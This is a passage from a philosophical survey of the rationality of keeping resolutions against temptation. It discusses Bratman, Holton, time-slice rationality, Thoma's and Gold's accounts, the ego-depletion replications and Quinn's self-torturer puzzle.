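Richard Holton summarises Bratman's test, the no-regret condition, in *Strength of Will* (2009). It has two parts:

- If you kept to the resolution, you would be glad about it at the end of the plan.
- If you didn't keep to it, you would regret that at the end of the plan.

The diner meets both conditions, but someone deciding whether to drink Kavka's toxin meets neither, since she would regret a day of needless illness if she drank and would have nothing to regret if she didn't. Gauthier's test gives the opposite verdict because it compares drinking with never having formed the intention. Bratman instead compares drinking with not drinking after she has formed the intention, and she has the million in both cases.

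Bratman also accepts what he calls the linking principle, that someone who rationally forms an intention by deliberating won't think she ought to abandon it when the time comes. Like the rule Beddor discusses against intending what one knows will be irrational, the principle counts against anyone who has thought the toxin case through, but not against Andreou's myopic planner.

Holton doubts that the regret test covers every case in which a person should stick to a commitment. His example is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. Yuri vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with, and all three lose trust in one another. He would be rational to persist with one of them, but whether he passes the test depends on his temperament.

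| Case | Glad to have kept to it? | Regret not keeping to it? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the second glass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | No | No | No |
| Yuri, if he is easily contented | Yes | No | No |
| Yuri, if he is never contented | No | Yes | No |

Unlike the diner, Yuri has two options, neither of which is clearly the one he should resist. His trouble comes from switching between them. Even so, the example shows that persistence can be rational for reasons that have little to do with regret.

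### Changing the present evaluation

Bratman's later work connects regret more closely with what the agent cares about when she acts. In *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), he argues that expected regret matters because of its significance to her present standpoint. The 2017 essay, written for the 2018 book, develops this idea with an example. Someone resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party that night, though she knows that at the party she will think it better to drink heavily.

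If a tempted agent keeps her resolution, she acts against what she judges best at the time, which looks like a failure to govern herself at that moment. If she abandons it, she breaks the continuity of her plan and fails to govern herself over time. Neither result fits the common idea that willpower is a prime example of self-government.

Bratman proposes that she also aims to govern her own life over time. If she cares enough about this, her morning resolution gives her an extra reason to stop at one drink. Because she evaluates her options by what matters to her, she now has grounds to revise her evaluation. If she does, she will favour having one drink, and stopping will no longer go against her judgement.

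The same aim helps with cases like Yuri's. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks neither choice is better, but he doesn't think they are equally good. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind for no new reason, each decision may be defensible when he makes it. He still fails to govern himself over time, whether or not he regrets anything.

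Bratman doesn't think people should govern themselves as much as possible, which would count against taking naps because people don't govern themselves while asleep. Other aims can also outweigh self-government, and when they do, the party guest may decisively reject her plan. But the proposal brings back the toxin puzzle, because drinking the toxin would continue the plan made the night before. Bratman replies that the plan extends to the time when the agent looks back on what she did. If she will then regret drinking, she isn't acting in harmony with her later self.

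This position is closer to the standard picture of rational choice than his earlier one. In 2005 he argued that the diner could rationally refuse a glass even though she still valued drinking it more highly than refusing. In the later work, she is under pressure to revise that evaluation, and if she does, she acts on what she now thinks best. This avoids Steele and Stefánsson's complaint that resolute choosers defy their own preferences.

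But the argument works only for people who care enough about governing themselves over time. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman argues that people who can plan and govern themselves in this way are under rational pressure to have that aim. The philosopher Sarah Paul is less convinced, because most people also value spontaneity and losing control, and don't want perfect self-government even as an ideal (quoted in Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve*, 2023).

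### Holton on not reopening the question

Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* takes a different approach, in which the tempted person avoids reconsidering. Schwenkler's *How Temptation Works* (2024) quotes the book's main example. Homer has resolved to run every day, starting on Saturday morning. When his alarm goes off, he is comfortable in bed and tired after a draining week. He thinks he could start next weekend, and he begins to wonder whether he wants to be an early-morning runner at all.

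Holton calls this change judgement shift. He argues that temptation often works by corrupting people's judgement of what is best, not by overpowering it. Homer can't rely on his judgement to get him out of bed if it now favours staying there.

According to Holton, a resolution consists of two intentions. Homer, for example, intends to run, and he also intends not to let that intention be deflected. If he gets up without reconsidering whether to run, his judgement has no chance to shift. This takes effort, and Holton calls the ability to do it willpower. He thinks of willpower as a skill or perhaps a separate faculty, which people can strengthen through exercise and exhaust through overuse.

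To explain when this is rational, Holton asks which tendencies a person should have. It is rational to tend not to reconsider when:

- the person faces the very temptation that the resolution was meant to overcome; or
- their judgement is worse than it was when they made the resolution.

It is rational to tend to reconsider when:

- the original reasons no longer apply;
- circumstances are importantly different from what the person expected; or
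- the person made an important mistake in forming the resolution.

By these rules, Homer should reconsider if he injures his ankle, but not because his bed is warm. This is a two-tier argument, since it justifies getting up by the value of a general tendency. But Holton accepts that if Homer did reconsider and concluded that he should stay in bed, it would be irrational for him to run. Bratman thinks a defence of willpower should go further, because people often reconsider their resolutions and sometimes keep to them anyway.

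### The evidence on willpower

Holton based his account of judgement shift partly on experiments Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller published in 1983. Children who were waiting for a better treat could ring a bell to end the wait and get a lesser one. According to Bruxvoort, Holton's interpretation is that the children focused on the sweet they could have immediately and felt an urge to ring the bell. Once they realised they would probably give in, they changed their opinion of the options so that they wouldn't be acting against their own judgement.

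Research also suggests that people can wait longer when they don't dwell on the reward. In *Attention in Delay of Gratification* (1970), Walter Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen tested 32 nursery-school children. On average, the children waited about eleven minutes when both treats were out of sight but only about one minute when both were in view. The evidence is modest, with only eight children in each condition, but it fits Holton's view that resisting temptation depends on where people direct their thoughts.

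Mischel and his colleagues later reported that children who had waited longer did better academically as teenagers. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan tested this claim with more than 900 children in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018). Among children whose mothers hadn't completed college, the association was about half as strong as in the original studies. It shrank by another two-thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. These results weaken the claim that waiting at age four predicts later success. They don't bear directly on Holton's account, because the researchers didn't test whether children wait longer when they can't see the treats.

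The evidence that willpower runs out has fared worse. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked some of their 67 student participants to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone. These students then gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about eight minutes, while students who had been allowed the chocolate lasted about nineteen. A 2010 review by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the idea and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

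Hagger and colleagues then coordinated a replication at 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, published in 2016. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2021, Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported a similar effect, 0.06, from 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. If a short bout of self-control makes the next one harder, the effect in tasks like these is tiny.

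Holton can give up the claim that willpower tires like a muscle and still hold that people resist temptation by refusing to reconsider their resolutions, but he then has less evidence that this refusal involves a distinct faculty. Philosophers still discuss that idea, and Koi (2026) considers whether self-control is a general-purpose capacity or one that people use only to act on their evaluative judgements.

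### Can a resolution withstand temptation?

Even if people have willpower, it isn't obvious why a second intention should help. The philosophers Sarah Paul and John Maier both raised this objection, and Liberman (2016) developed it in *Reconsidering Resolutions*. Liberman asks why the desire to find out what happens in the next episode of a programme wouldn't also tempt a viewer to reconsider her resolution to turn off the television. In outline, the argument is:

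1. Temptation gives the viewer an apparent reason to watch another episode.
2. She can't rationally watch it without intending to, so she has an equally strong apparent reason to form that intention.
3. This gives her an equally strong apparent reason to reconsider her intention to stop.
4. She then has an equally strong apparent reason to reconsider her intention not to reconsider.

The argument assumes that when a person seems to have a reason to pursue an end, she seems to have an equally strong reason to take the only rational means to it. If so, whatever tempts her to break the first intention also tempts her to give up the second.

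Holton could reply that people don't always follow such reasons through. Homer may be out of bed before he considers whether he has a reason to reconsider. This reply is plausible, but it explains his getting up mostly by habit and only a little by the second intention. It also doesn't describe someone who feels tempted and consciously resists. Paul argues that Holton's agent must regard the action as up to her and see that her reasons for it now look weak, yet not treat the question as open. She thinks this state of mind borders on bad faith.

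Liberman's own solution replaces the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. Someone who has resolved not to eat doughnuts may lose interest in avoiding them once a box arrives at work. But she may still want to be the kind of person who carries out her plans, which gives her a separate reason not to reopen the question.

Bruxvoort replies that temptation can crowd out this desire too. A person can be effective without keeping every resolution, so she can easily tell herself that one exception won't matter. Keeping every resolution can even be self-defeating, as when an athlete follows a training plan so rigidly that she gets injured.

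Schwenkler points out that people also break resolutions without reconsidering them. He describes a writer who decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. The writer fetches coffee, tidies his bibliography and reads a chapter that might be useful. By noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. He never decided to stop writing, and each distraction seemed compatible with his plan. In the same way, Homer might persuade himself that a jog around the block counts as a run.

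Refusing to reconsider doesn't help in these cases, because the person's decision never changes. Expected regret doesn't help either, because the writer doesn't realise that he is failing. The problem arises when a resolution leaves room for interpretation, as "get enough work done today" does far more than "one episode".

### When regret is a poor guide

Even when people correctly predict that they will regret a choice, the regret may not be a decisive reason against it. In 2014 Andreou gave the example of a woman who resolves before giving birth to do without an epidural, but during labour comes to think it would be better to have one. Kannan, Jamison and Datta note in *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* that many women who choose natural childbirth eventually ask for an epidural.

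If she knows that she will regret having the epidural and would be proud of having managed without it, then by Bratman's test she should stick to her resolution. But her regret may be misguided. Once the pain is over, she may no longer appreciate how bad it was, and while in labour she may have been a better judge of whether to relieve it. In the wine case, by contrast, it is natural to trust the diner's later view because the temptation seems to distort her judgement.

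Bratman gives a partial reply in the 2017 essay, where the regret that matters is the agent's response when she looks back on what she believed about the facts at the time. This rules out regret based on hindsight, such as wishing she had refused the epidural because the labour turned out to be short. It doesn't obviously rule out the regret of someone who remembers that she was in severe pain but no longer feels how much that mattered.

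The timing of regret causes a further difficulty. Keinan and Kivetz report in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people increasingly regret having resisted temptation as time passes. A diner might be glad the next morning that she refused the wine and wish years later that she had enjoyed more of her dinners. Bratman would judge her choice by her attitude when the plan ends, but it isn't clear when a policy about wine ends.

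Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, focuses on a narrower kind of regret, connected with whether people can trust their own earlier intentions. This account gives less weight to feelings that merely come later. But a woman in labour may reasonably doubt whether to trust a resolution she made before she knew what the pain was like.

A resolution can be useful even to someone who breaks it. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, borrows Andreou's idea that resolutions can serve as "anchor points". A viewer who resolved to watch one episode might stop after an extra hour, whereas without the resolution she might have watched the whole season. This benefit doesn't depend on regret, and it gives her no reason to think that one episode was exactly the right number.

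### Plan worship and the virtue of resolve

If regret can't always justify keeping a resolution, those who defend keeping it may want to count the resolution itself as a reason. They then have to answer the charge of plan worship, which is that the advantages of being someone who keeps plans don't show that a person should keep this particular one. Sun makes the point with Sartre's gambler, who resolves to quit but finds the next day that his resolution doesn't restrain him. If he gambles once and then returns to his resolution, he needn't lose any of the benefits of planning.

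Sun nevertheless thinks he acts irrationally, because a resolution creates a new reason, much as a promise does. Someone who resolves to do yoga at six can get up because she told herself she would, even if her original reasons no longer move her. Sun argues that this view can answer the bootstrapping objection.

In discussing promises to oneself, Liberman mentions a weakness in the comparison with promises. The person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so if the gambler made a promise to himself, he can apparently release himself as soon as he wants to gamble. A defender of Sun's view would have to explain why a release prompted by temptation doesn't count. That explanation, more than the comparison with promising, would then show why the gambler should resist.

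Bruxvoort, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* in December 2023, looks for a remedy in a person's character. She accepts that resolutions mark decisions that people shouldn't lightly revise, but she doubts that forming one helps them much to resist temptation. Temptation makes some reasons vivid and others easy to forget. If Bri has resolved to save money by eating at home and her friends invite her to a favourite restaurant, she won't weigh her reasons impartially, because the company and the food will seem much more important than her savings.

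Bruxvoort argues that Bri needs resolve, a virtue that shapes what she wants as well as how she deliberates. A resolute person remembers why she made a decision, can anticipate how she would feel about abandoning it and generally wants to do what she has resolved to do. She still recognises the attractions of the restaurant, but they don't stop her from thinking about other things.

People can develop this trait partly by managing themselves. Someone who dislikes running might listen to her favourite music while she runs. If she also pays attention to what is good about running, such as the clarity of mind, she may come to enjoy it for its own sake. Bruxvoort cites psychological research suggesting that people with good self-control often succeed because they feel less temptation rather than resist more of it. Her account therefore doesn't depend on the idea that willpower gets depleted,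 an effect the large replications failed to find.

Bruxvoort also mostly sets aside the question of whether it is rational to act against one's present preferences. She follows Paul in treating steadiness as part of living well, not as a strict requirement of rationality. Developing resolve may spare the television viewer many future temptations, but it won't help her much if the first episode has just ended and she isn't yet resolute. If she watches another, Paul can call her irresolute, but not irrational for that reason alone.

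## Is resisting temptation ever instrumentally required? The debate since 2015

Suppose the television viewer finishes her first episode and starts a second. To show that this is instrumentally irrational, a critic must show that it serves some aim of hers badly, but at that moment she prefers watching two episodes to any alternative. Since 2015, philosophers have argued over whether her earlier resolution, her later regret or anything else can count against that preference.

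### Rationality one moment at a time

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden defends the view of that name, which combines two claims. The first is that the attitudes a person ought to have at one time don't directly depend on those she has at other times. The second is that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should influence her in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

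Past attitudes can still matter by affecting the viewer's present state of mind. If she remembers resolving to stop, the memory may be evidence about what is best, much as a friend's advice would be, but the resolution itself does not require her to stop.

Hedden's main argument relies on puzzles about personal identity. A woman steps into a teletransporter in New York. It scans and destroys her body, then builds one exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, as both or as neither. Hedden thinks we can work out what each copy ought to believe from her evidence, without settling this question. A rule that ties a person's beliefs to her own earlier beliefs gets this wrong, because it applies to the copy in Los Angeles only if she is the woman who left New York.

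He also appeals to a mild form of internalism, the idea that being rational means responding sensibly to one's own perspective, which he takes to consist of one's present mental states. In an example from Arntzenius, a coin toss sends a traveller to Shangri La either through the mountains or by the sea. The guardians there give anyone who arrives by sea a false memory of crossing the mountains. A traveller who crosses the mountains is certain of her route on the way, but once she arrives she should give it a probability of only one half, because she would have the same memory either way.

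These examples concern belief, but Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, takes a similar approach to action. He argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. Since nobody can make a whole series of decisions at one moment, he concludes that a series can't be rational or irrational as a whole.

Hedden illustrates this with Parfit's example of a left-wing Russian nobleman. At twenty, the nobleman can commit $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. He knows that by sixty he will be right-wing and will want to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to donate to the causes he supports at that age, whatever he does at the other. But the two donations cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. Hedden calls making both donations a tragic sequence and denies that it shows any irrationality.

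The sophisticated viewer's decision to leave the television off is tragic in the same sense, because at every point she would rather watch one episode and stop. Hedden accepts that someone who takes her own weakness of will into account may miss the best outcome without being at all irrational.

Critics object that much of what we call rational takes time. A review of Hedden's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of finishing a degree, which requires a stable commitment to a subject. Podgorski (2016) argues that there can be norms for reasoning, which is itself a process. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that any such norms would derive from more basic ones that apply at a moment. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm across time, which requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans.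 Thoma notes that by 2024 Andreou was also defending a view on which the standards of instrumental rationality apply directly to series of choices.

Even if the critics are right about reasoning and planning, they may be wrong about the viewer, because a norm that requires her to fill in a plan doesn't forbid her to drop it when her preferences change.

### Why changing course looks foolish

If rationality never requires people to stick to their past plans, it is odd that changing one's mind so often looks irrational. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain this without assuming any norms of rationality that apply across time.

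In the first of two imaginary game shows, one box contains a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes, then choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in that box. A moment later skiing appeals to you more, so you take the skiing box and leave the voucher behind. Each choice can be rational when you make it, though the two together look foolish. You get the voucher only if you take the box you put it in, so the beach box is a sensible place for it as long as you think you are at least as likely to choose the beach as skiing.

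In the second show, you prefer a ranch holiday to a cruise, and everyone knows there is a five-in-six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. You put the voucher there. The ranch holiday turns out to be in box A, so you take that box and lose the voucher. You lose the same $50, but this time nobody would call you irrational.

Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden your mistake only in the first show. If you had taken the beach holiday, you would have seemed to have wanted it all along. People depend on others' cooperation, so they benefit from appearing steady and good at predicting what they will want. Doody suggests that, because of this benefit, social evolution has given people a desire to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves, even when nobody is watching. Someone who ignores this desire when nothing outweighs it fails to serve an aim she has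 now.

The desire matters less when the stakes are high, when a long time passes between the choices, or when a choice changes the kind of person someone is. Doody uses this to explain why we forgive a version of Sartre's young man who joins the army, completes his training and then goes home to his mother. The viewer has none of these excuses, so we should expect to judge her harshly.

Her ranking after the first episode is supposed to cover everything she then cares about, including how she will later see herself. If she still ranks two episodes first, something else she cares about outweighs her desire for a flattering story about herself, so that desire doesn't show that she ought to stop.

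### If present preferences are the standard

Time-slice rationality limits the standard to the viewer's present state of mind, but that may include more than her present ranking. In her 2018 chapter *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma argues that this difference is decisive. She uses "preference-based instrumental rationality" for the usual assumption that preferences over outcomes set the standard. She argues that defenders of willpower fail to make their case if they accept this assumption, and that if they reject it, their arguments either still fail or, with one exception, become unnecessary.

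She begins with Gauthier's two-tier argument. Under his test, the viewer should stop after the first episode, because without a resolution she would have watched nothing, and she still prefers one episode to none.

But the argument requires this way of deliberating to be the best by her own lights, and it no longer is once her ranking has changed. She now most wants to watch two episodes. Under Gauthier's test, she could never have carried out a plan to watch two, because before the break she preferred watching none to watching two. Her present preferences favour a way of deliberating that would have allowed that plan. Hume's farmers don't have this problem, because their preferences never change. Gauthier tried to prevent the viewer's new preferences from determining what she should do, but they still do so by determining which way of deliberating is best.

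Gauthier's later appeal to "vanishing point" preferences, the ones the viewer keeps about other days, has a similar problem. Suppose that on Monday she values a second episode that day 2 units more than stopping, but values a second episode on each of the next four days 3 units less than stopping. The table compares three policies by her Monday preferences.

| Policy | Monday | Tuesday to Friday | Total |
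|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | +2 | −12 | −10 |
| Continue just this once | +2 | 0 | +2 |

For the agent, always stopping is much better than always continuing, but stopping every time except once is better still. A higher-level policy of never making exceptions doesn't help, because she would prefer a policy that allows just this exception. Gauthier has to assume that she must treat similar cases alike. Thoma replies that instrumental rationality doesn't require this of someone who doesn't desire such consistency.

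Giving in on Monday might also make the viewer more likely to give in later. With these numbers, stopping is better if giving in once leads to more than two-thirds of an extra lapse on average. But stopping would then best satisfy her present preferences, so she wouldn't need a two-tier argument for it.

McClennen's defence of resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's time slices has a different problem. Suppose first that the slices are separate agents. The slice that has to stop then had no say in the resolution. Thoma compares this slice to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break and returns to find that his neighbour has done the rest in the hope of getting help in return. The farmer may think it would be nice to help, but unless he cares about being nice, instrumental rationality gives him no reason to.

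If the slices are instead stages of one agent, then the viewer has changed her mind, and her new preferences replace the old ones. In the matching farming case, A has promised to help B, but B has since taken a dislike to A and would rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for A to insist on helping. McClennen's comparison works only if the later slice is close enough to the earlier one to regard the resolution as her own, but separate enough that her change of mind doesn't cancel it. Thoma doesn't see how both could plausibly be true.

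A defender could instead say that the viewer should aim at whatever is best for all her time slices together. But she may not care about preferences she no longer has, and a requirement to satisfy them anyway would not be instrumental.

### If underlying concerns are the standard

The second half of the dilemma starts from the idea that preferences summarise more basic desires and that the summary can be wrong. The viewer wants to finish her work and to have an interesting break, and she may rank watching two episodes first without having given her work its full weight. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) defends these basic desires as the standard of instrumental rationality in general. By that standard, some core requirements of decision theory apply only to people who want their choices to be stable.

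If the viewer's underlying concerns shift along with her preferences, the earlier problems return. If her concerns stay the same and favor watching only one episode, then she fails to do what best serves them by starting a second. This argument doesn't rely on her resolution, the best way of deliberating, or cooperation between her time-slices. It is rational for her to stop, whatever method she uses, and the remaining problem is how she can get herself to do it.

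This explanation is compatible with time-slice rationality, because she has those concerns at the moment she gives in. It can also support giving in. Thoma notes that in Andreou's epidural case, the woman's preference during labour may reflect her concerns better than her resolution did, in which case instrumental rationality may require her to abandon the resolution.

*Managing temptation* (2024) gives a related account of poor self-control, on which a person who departs from a rational plan acts on a part of her psychology that she doesn't identify with. She may accept the desire itself but not its strength, as an addict may accept wanting a drug but not the overpowering craving. On this account, she has to keep to a plan only if her preferences and beliefs haven't changed, so it doesn't show that a viewer whose concerns have really shifted ought to stop watching.

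Thoma allows one exception in which a two-tier argument may still be useful. The viewer's concerns might be stable but fit several rankings equally well, including the one she had before the break and the one she has after the first episode. Both rankings put one episode above none. If she keeps switching between them and foresees that she will, she ends up watching no television, which is definitely worse by her concerns than watching one episode. She therefore has reason to keep to one ranking, or at least to act as if she did.

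This gives her a reason to be steady, but not necessarily a reason to watch only one episode. She could be just as steady by adopting the second ranking from the start and watching two. If she gives in after planning to stop, she gets an outcome that is best on one acceptable ranking, so it is hard to say that the result is bad by the standard of her own concerns. Thoma regards the exception as a special case and isn't sure that it is possible.

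### The slice and the person

Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, tries to defend cooperation within one person by borrowing the idea of team reasoning from game theory. A member of a team asks what would be best for the team to do, then does her part. The viewer may watch a second episode if she asks what she should do now, but stop if she asks what she should do as a person over time and what part she now has to play. Gold calls the latter intrapersonal team reasoning.

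Resisting temptation involves more than caring about one's future. Suppose a student has to study on eight of ten evenings to pass an exam. Passing adds 20 to her utility, and each evening of study subtracts 1. If she expects to study on only five other evenings, studying tonight would subtract 1 and add nothing, even if she cares equally about all ten evenings. If she reasons this way every night, she fails. If she instead compares whole patterns of study, she sees that studying on exactly eight evenings is best, with a net gain of 12, and she can use a plan to settle which eight.

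In this account, the slice that makes the plan acts as a director and passes the plan to later slices through memory, so they don't have to work it out again. Remembering the plan may also prompt a slice to identify with the whole person, which is how Gold thinks resolutions help people resist temptation.

The director can't be sure that this will happen, so she may have to estimate its probability, which Gold calls omega. She then weighs the risk of pressing play just as a sophisticated chooser would. Gold also explains why the later slice might stop even though she prefers to continue.

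Gold answers Thoma's objection about time slices by distinguishing a slice's relation to other slices from her relation to the person. After the first episode, the viewer's current slice has changed her mind, but the person's judgement about the break as a whole hasn't. Gold compares the slice to a government that can repeal earlier laws but is supposed to act for the whole nation. If the slice identifies with the person, the person's resolution is also her own to carry out.

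The person's stable judgement in Gold's account resembles Thoma's stable underlying concerns, but the two disagree about a viewer who gives in. Thoma thinks she makes an instrumental mistake if her concerns haven't changed, while Gold thinks she may be choosing perfectly well as a time-slice.

Gold concludes that resisting and giving in can each be instrumentally rational, depending on whether the agent identifies with the person over time or with her present time-slice. She can't use instrumental rationality to choose between the two, because it takes her aims as given and her aims depend on which she identifies with. The benefit to the person over time doesn't settle the choice, since a family or all of humanity would also benefit if she identified with them.

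Resisting temptation therefore needs a non-instrumental justification, and Gold sketches two. The first is that people need to see themselves as lasting over time in order to pursue long projects or protect their health, though she acknowledges that the same need might sometimes lead them to identify with a group. The second is the aim, described by Bratman, of governing one's own life over time.

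Rioux (2022), in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, objects to relying on this aim because it adds a drawback to giving in that had nothing to do with the original decision. She thinks it would be better for a person to keep a resolution for the reasons that led her to make it.

### Distrusting one's own judgement

Rioux's alternative relies on evidence that one's own judgement is unreliable. In her example, Julia works out that she owes a friend $60. Julia knows she has taken a drug that is very likely to impair her arithmetic. The drug has had no effect and her answer is correct, but Rioux thinks Julia still shouldn't rely on it.

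Liam is in a similar position. He has resolved not to drink at a friend's wedding because he is running a marathon two days later. At the wedding, he judges that celebrating with his friends matters more, and the facts available to him support this. But he knows that committed runners often misjudge such situations and regret it. Rioux argues that Liam can't properly use his new reasons, because he has evidence that he can't reliably tell what they support. This leaves him with the reasons he had before the wedding, so he should return to his original judgement. Even if he still thinks he should drink, it is more rational for him not to.

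If the viewer has often misjudged how much a second episode is worth, she can reason in the same way without knowing that she is wrong today. This reasoning is also compatible with time-slice rationality, because she has the evidence of her past misjudgments now.

However, Julia's sums have correct answers, so her arithmetic can be unreliable. If the standard is the viewer's present preferences, they have no separate fact to get wrong. Regret on a hundred afternoons would show only that her preferences will change back. Rioux's argument therefore needs a standard other than present preferences, such as underlying concerns.

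The table applies these views to the viewer's decision to start a second episode, assuming that watching only one is best for her as a person over time and that she has strong evidence that she has misjudged similar choices.

| How the view judges her | Her concerns are unchanged and favour stopping | Her concerns now favour continuing | Her concerns are unchanged and fit either ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
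| By her present preferences | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| By her underlying concerns | A mistake | Rational | No definite mistake |
| As a person over time | Irrational | Irrational | Irrational |
| By her evidence of unreliability | Irrational | Irrational, even though her judgement is correct | Irrational |

### Have her concerns changed?

On Thoma's view, whether the viewer makes a mistake depends on her underlying concerns, which nobody can observe directly. Thoma suggests that because the change is temporary, it may be evidence that the viewer is only briefly confused about what she wants. This is weak evidence, because desires can also be temporary without any confusion, as when people want lunch at noon but not at two.

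Later regret is weak evidence too, as the epidural case shows. Evidence from the moment of temptation would be more useful. One could ask the viewer, before the break and again after the first episode, how much she cares about finishing her work and how much about the programme. If her answers stay the same while her ranking reverses, she has probably misjudged what her concerns support. If she now cares much less about the work, her concerns have probably shifted.

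One could also remind her of something she already knows, such as what she has to finish by six o'clock. If the reminder restores her original ranking, she had probably lost sight of a concern she still had. If she still ranks two episodes first after the reminder and a few minutes' thought, a real shift is more likely.

Her preferences about other days provide further evidence, but only if the days are comparable. She may want another episode today but only one tomorrow because today's ended on a cliffhanger. A better test is what she would want tomorrow if that episode ended on a cliffhanger too.

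New information complicates all these tests. As Rioux notes, following Holton, people can learn from direct contact with a temptation that the reward is greater than they expected. If the first episode turns out to be unusually good, the viewer may change her ranking without changing her concerns or making any mistake. To rule this out, one could tell her before another break how good the next episode is and see whether she still plans to stop after one.

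People may also have fewer settled preferences than these tests require. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In one study, students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. They also stated what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday exactly as good as the first one. Most chose the better-paid job but named a salary above $36,500, which implied that they preferred the job with more holiday.

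Anyone testing the viewer should therefore ask the same questions in the same way each time. Even then, she may have stable desires to finish her work and to enjoy her break without a settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other. If many people are like this, Thoma's exception is more common than she suggests, and fewer people who give in to temptation are clearly mistaken by the standard of their own concerns.

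## Many small indulgences: the self-torturer and vague projects, 1990 to 2025

The television viewer gets into trouble because her ranking changes after the first episode. A person whose preferences never change can do herself just as much harm if she faces a long series of choices, each of which seems to make her almost no worse off. The standard philosophical example comes from Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

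### A loop in stable preferences

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings, numbered 0 to 1,000. Each setting adds so little current that she can't tell it from the one below. She can tell distant settings apart, though, and the highest ones are excruciating. Once a week she can try every setting. She must then return to the one she was on and decide whether to move up by one. If she does, she gets $10,000 but can never permanently move back down.

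The self-torturer wants to be both rich and comfortable. Whatever setting she is on, the next one feels the same and pays $10,000 more, so she prefers it. If she acts on that preference every week, then after about nineteen years she will have $10 million and be in permanent agony. She would rather have stayed at setting 0 with none of the money.

Her preferences are cyclic. She prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000. This violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Naive and resolute choosers both begin by picking the best plan, but these preferences leave no best plan to pick, because for every stopping point there is another that she likes better.

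Loops can arise in more ordinary ways. The encyclopedia describes Jay, who is comparing three jobs. Job A is very stimulating but badly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull but very well paid. Jay prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the difference in pay seems too small to justify a duller job. But he prefers C to A, because that difference in pay is large enough to matter. Similarly, the self-torturer disregards the small differences in pain between neighbouring settings, but she can't disregard their total.

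Quinn thought most people were like the self-torturer in some way, since one more bite gives us pleasure and doesn't make us look fatter, but many bites do. Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023) adds the examples of saving too little and damaging the environment. Someone who never saves for retirement may have present-biased preferences that reverse every payday, or she may believe all along, correctly, that a single contribution hardly matters.

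*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) compares the self-torturer with an amnesiac who gets the same offers. He doesn't remember the earlier steps, blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems sensible each time he accepts, even though he ends up in agony. The self-torturer knows about the whole series and seems irrational if she ends up in agony. Because both face the same pair of settings at every step, a solution must explain why knowing about the series makes a difference.

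### Is there a best place to stop?

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out the orthodox decision theorists' case that the self-torturer is wrong to prefer the next setting every time. An extra $10,000 means less to her the richer she gets, while each step adds to her pain. Eventually she reaches a setting where the next payment is worth less to her than avoiding the added pain, and that setting is the best one. Economists find the best level of pollution in the same way, by asking when one more unit would do more harm than good.

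To put numbers on this, suppose that her money at setting *n* is worth 100√*n* to her and that her pain costs her 5*n*.

| Setting | Money | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 47 | $470,000 | 686 | 235 | 451 |
| 100 | $1 million | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 173 | $1.73 million | 1,315 | 865 | 450 |
| 400 | $4 million | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
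| 1,000 | $10 million | 3,162 | 5,000 | −1,838 |

Each of the first hundred steps makes her better off, and each later one makes her worse off. The step from 100 to 101 makes her worse off by only about 0.01, so she could easily mistake it for an improvement. Whatever the exact formula, if a single number measures how good each setting is for her, and that number is lower at 1,000 than at 0, then at least one step must lower it.

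Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argue that a step the self-torturer can't feel could still make her pain worse. They suppose that she tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. If she calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, they think she has evidence that the second hurts slightly more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, and not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They add that the puzzle doesn't depend on the steps being impossible to feel, since someone could reasonably accept $100,000 for a barely noticeable increase in pain and still refuse any sum for a life of torment.

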